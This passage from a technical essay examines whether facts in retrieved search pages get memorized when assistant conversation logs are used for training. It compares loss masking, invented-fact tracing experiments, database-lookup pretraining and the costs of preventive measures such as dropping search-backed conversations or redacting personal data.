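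### A second student that keeps the pages

To test whether the missing text is responsible, the developer can train another student from the same starting weights on the same conversations in the same order, but with the retrieved pages kept in the input and masked from the loss. The loss covers the same answer tokens for both students, so any gap in closed-book accuracy beyond the normal variation between training runs is due to removing the pages. Based on the planted-secret experiments, the gap should be large for facts that recur often.

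If only the student trained on records without the retrieved pages learns the facts, removing the pages caused the learning. If both students learn them equally well, the mask may have failed, or a length limit may have cut off the pages before training. The students could also have learned the facts from other training data.

If neither student learns anything, the facts may have appeared too rarely. The developer can check this by adding invented codes to the stripped records, repeated often enough that a student should memorize them. If the student can't recall even those codes, the test isn't sensitive enough to support any conclusion.

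Testing the students with the page supplied would show whether one of them had just trained badly. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* includes a test of this kind, in which models were given the passage containing the answer and had to reply immediately. Training raised a small student's accuracy from 38.6% to 56.5%. Long pages also make training examples longer, so to control for this, a developer might train another student with irrelevant pages of the same length. Training several students multiplies the cost. Smaller models would be cheaper, but they might memorize more or less than the full-sized one.

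### Events after the pretraining cutoff

Outsiders can't remove records from a provider's training set, but they can ask the model about events after its pretraining data ended. The best questions have answers that nobody could have predicted, such as the magnitude of an earthquake rather than the winner of an election with a clear favourite.

A correct answer with search turned off shows that the fact reached the model after the stated cutoff date, but not how. The model could have learned it from documents added in a later stage of training or from examples that people wrote. The provider may also have put it in the instructions that accompany every conversation, or given the wrong cutoff date. Some developers release both the pretrained model and the finished assistant, so an outsider can question both. If only the assistant gives the right magnitude, it probably learned the figure during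 fine-tuning, although the pretrained model may contain the fact and fail to produce it when asked. Wrong answers are weak evidence about whether the model absorbed anything else in the log, including facts from before the cutoff that the pretrained model lacked.

Language models trained only on old text allow an extreme version of this test. Suppose a developer trains a model on books printed before 1930, then teaches it to chat using conversations that a modern assistant wrote. If the model can then name the first person on the moon, it probably learned the fact from those conversations. The developer should also question the model before the chat training, because collections of old books can include modern introductions and misdated editions. If the model knows a fact only after the chat training, that is good evidence that it learned the fact from the assistant's conversations. The test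 doesn't show whether the assistant retrieved the fact, since a modern assistant can name Neil Armstrong without looking anything up.

### Invented facts in a search index

A developer who invents the facts can follow them through every stage:

1. Invent several hundred museums and give each a random four-digit visitor code.
2. Add a page about each museum to the assistant's search index, but keep the pages off the public web so that no crawler can collect them.
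3. Have test users ask about some of the museums in their own words, some once and others many times.
4. For each conversation, check whether the search returned the page, whether the answer stated the code, what the log kept, and whether the conversation reached the training file.
5. After training, ask the new model for every code with search turned off.

Lucky guesses are easy to rule out. If the model tries 100 codes and has a one-in-10,000 chance of guessing each, it has about a 1% chance of getting at least one right and about a one-in-20,000 chance of getting at least two.

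Which codes the model recalls shows how they reached the weights. If it recalls only codes that the assistant stated, they came through the answers. If it also recalls codes from pages that the assistant read but didn't use, the training loss probably included the pages. If it recalls codes that nobody asked about, the index leaked into the training data by some other route.

A positive result would provide the direct measurement that is still missing, covering retrieval, logging and training in one system. After a negative result, the counts from step 4 show where the codes were lost. If 500 answers stated a code but only three reached the training file, the model had hardly any chance to learn the codes, and the result shows more about how the provider selects data than about memorization.

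An outsider could run the same test by publishing an invented page on a site that admits search crawlers but blocks training crawlers, asking a commercial assistant about the page, and then asking the provider's next model about it. Other invented pages that nobody asks about would be the controls. A positive result would be striking, but a negative one would prove almost nothing because so few of the test conversations would be likely to enter training in stripped form. If the provider trains on 1% of conversations and strips half of those, as in the illustrative estimate for production logs, 20 questions would produce an average of 0.1 stripped records.

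### Leftover citation codes

Some text carries visible traces of a search. ChatGPT marks its sources with short codes that identify the conversation turn and search result by number. Its interface normally turns these codes into links, but they sometimes remain when people copy an answer. Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing" page lists them, along with tags in web addresses that name ChatGPT, to help editors recognize pasted text.

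A leftover code is good evidence that the text came from an assistant with search, but not that any model has absorbed the fact next to it. A student model that writes such codes without having a search tool has probably trained on text that contained them, but it could attach them to facts it made up. The codes are more useful for screening training data, because a record that contains a code but no search results has probably lost its source. This screening can miss records that have lost both their codes and their search results.

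### What the masking experiments measured

The simplest way to prevent absorption is to keep the retrieved page in the record and mask it. Three groups have compared training with and without the mask, though for other reasons.

*Search-R1* used reinforcement learning and a real collection of Wikipedia passages. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the search engine during training with a language model that wrote the documents, some of them deliberately unhelpful. They then tested the trained models with Google Search. Lyngkhoi and colleagues fine-tuned small student models on a larger model's recorded searches.

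| System and student size | Test | Page masked | Page not masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B | Average of seven question sets | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| ZeroSearch, 3B | Average of the same seven sets | 36.07% | 34.53% |
| AgentTune, 0.5B | Questions about contracts | 45.8% | 41.0% |
| AgentTune, 1.5B | European human-rights cases | 55.4% | 49.5% |

The mask helped every time, although its advantage in ZeroSearch is small and disappears on two of the seven question sets. These scores measure how well the models did their tasks, not what they memorized. A model could score higher with search while remembering either more or less of what it had read.

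An unmasked page probably leaves more in the weights than a masked one after ordinary fine-tuning. The effect of reinforcement learning is less predictable, because it makes an unmasked page more probable after a successful attempt and less probable after a failed one.

Lyngkhoi and colleagues also trained students on answers alone, which is closer to training on a stripped record. On the contract questions, a student trained this way scored 28.5%, slightly below the 29.4% the same model scored before training. The masked records also contained the teacher's searches and reasoning, so the missing pages explain only part of the gap between 28.5% and 45.8%. Adding generated reasoning to the questions and answers, still without the searches, raised the score to 36.5%.

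### The answer still counts

A mask on the page does not cover an answer that paraphrases the page. The loss in AgentTune makes this explicit:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid q, y_{<i})$$

Here q is the question and w is each token's weight, which is 0 for tool results, 2 for tool calls, and 1 for the model's reasoning and final answer. The words "closes at 8 p.m." therefore have a weight of 0 on the museum's page but 1 when the model repeats them in its reasoning or answer.

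This does little harm while the page is in the input, but if a later processing step deletes the page, the record becomes a stripped one. A developer could exclude the copied time from the loss as well, but the student would then get less practice in reporting what it has read.

Converting an agent's logs into training examples can remove an answer's source in ways that are easy to miss. AgentTune, for example, drops the entries for the agent's memory store during conversion. An answer based on a remembered detail could then lose its source even if all the search results are kept. In a book on turning Claude's recorded work into training data, Verma tells developers to discard screenshots if the student model can read only text. That would remove the source of any answer Claude had read off the screen.

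The mask can also fail. The TRL setting that limits the loss to the assistant's messages relies on markers in the template that formats each conversation. Verma found that the template for Qwen3.5 lacks these markers. Depending on the version, TRL either stops with an error or excludes every token from the loss. In the second case, the model learns nothing, but its training curve may look normal.

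Verma recommends labelling each piece of text with its origin when creating the record. Before training, the developer should check that the mask has the same length as the text, includes some of the assistant's words and excludes every tool result. Printing one example with the mask marked on it takes about 30 seconds. A record stripped of its tool results would still pass these checks, so the developer also has to check that every search request is followed by its result, and compare the records with the original log in case the request is missing too.

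### Moving facts into a database

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start of pretraining. A smaller model, trained on examples from GPT-4o, extracted 54.6 million facts from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. Each fact has an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and 15 August 1769. The software stored the facts in a database and inserted a lookup into the text wherever a fact occurred.

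During training, the loss covers the lookup request and the ordinary text but excludes the returned value. This trains the model to look up Napoleon's birth date, for example, and use the result, but doesn't directly train it to predict the date. When someone uses the model, it writes the request and the database supplies the value.

The researchers compared a model of 382 million parameters with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same articles. They scored biographies with FActScore and used T-REx to test whether the models could fill in a missing word in a short factual statement.

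| Model | Biographies (FActScore) | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.0 | 52.0% |
| Lookup model with its database | 31.9 | 58.1% |
| Lookup model with the database turned off | 12.8 | 38.5% |

The large drop when the database is turned off shows how much the model relies on lookups. Comparing it with the ordinary model is a fairer way to judge what is in its weights. The two score almost the same on biographies, at 12.8 and 14.0, which is little evidence that masking kept facts out. The lookup model scores 13.5 points lower on T-REx, which suggests that it memorized less, but it may also be bad at answering without lookups because it never practised doing so. The remaining 38.5% is not necessarily all memorized knowledge, since some answers are easy to guess. For example, one question is to name an Indian man's occupation, "actor", given his name and year of birth.

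A smaller experiment with invented authors gives more direct evidence. Ordinary fine-tuning quickly reduced the loss on the looked-up values, but the loss stayed high throughout when the mask was used. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

Deleting facts was also easy. After the researchers removed 5% of the invented authors' facts from the database, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never trained on those facts. The deletion did not hurt the model's performance on other questions. This makes the method very attractive to a developer who promises to delete documents on request.

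The method requires annotating the training text and running extra lookups. Errors in the database or in matching a request to an entry can also produce wrong answers. The format would suit a closing time but not a page of advice on resetting a router. Nobody appears to have tried the method on an assistant's conversation logs, and the largest model that Zhao and colleagues pretrained this way was tiny by current standards.

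### The cost of each preventive measure

A provider that wants to keep training on ordinary conversations has several less demanding options. The entries below combine experimental results with inference because nobody has compared these measures on the same dataset.

| Measure | What it should keep out of the weights | What can still get in | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the page and mask it | Most facts the student can copy from the page | Facts whose page is cut off or hard to read | Storage, longer examples and permission to keep the page |
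| Drop search-backed conversations | Everything retrieved in them | Facts from searches that nobody recorded | Perhaps a third of the data, including most examples of answering from a source |
| Rewrite answers to remove unknown claims | Facts the student lacks | Claims that the test wrongly counts as known | Heavy computation and a less informative student |
| Remove personal data | Names, addresses and codes that the filter recognizes | Public facts and most business secrets | Low, apart from mistakes by the filter |
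| Record which answers used retrieval | Nothing by itself | Everything | Very low if the record is only a label |

Dropping examples works only if the developer drops whole conversations. Suppose the assistant looks up a museum's hours, and the user then asks whether there will be time for dinner after the visit. The second answer may repeat the closing time without a new search, so a filter that removes only the answers for which the assistant searched would keep it.

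Rewriting takes a lot of work because the developer has to find out what the student already knows. At ten student answers for each factual claim, Recall Rewrite requires about 115 student answers for every training answer, and the developer must repeat the work for a student with different knowledge. A provider that still has the retrieved page could reduce this work by testing only the claims that came from it. But that provider can usually keep the page in the record instead, which takes less work and preserves the full answer.

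Verma advises redacting user data before a record enters the training collection. This can backfire if, for example, the filter replaces a booking reference in the email but misses it in the assistant's reply. The record then matches the redacted-input condition of the planted-secret experiments, in which models memorized codes. Substituting the same invented code in both places would be safer, because the student could still practise copying and any code it memorized would be fake.

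The other measures depend on recording which answers used retrieval, although the record doesn't prevent absorption by itself. Without this label, a developer can't tell which conversations to drop or which pages to restore, and can't choose facts for a closed-book test. Developers should attach the label when the assistant answers, since it is often impossible to reconstruct later. Deciding how much else to store is harder. AgentTune logs tool calls and their results, so a developer can restore a page. However, the library does not redact its audit records. Lyngkhoi and colleagues warn that in their example of a bank's identity checks, a customer's name, date of birth, employer and income pass through those records into the data stored for retraining.

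A provider can avoid most of that risk by keeping only a label and, for public pages, the address and date of retrieval. It could then drop search-backed conversations but would have no reliable way to restore their pages. For public pages that the provider is allowed to keep, masking is probably the best choice, because the student still learns to answer from sources. If a privacy promise or a licence requires the provider to delete the retrieved text, the provider should also leave the conversation out of training, unless it can remove everything in the answer that came from that text.
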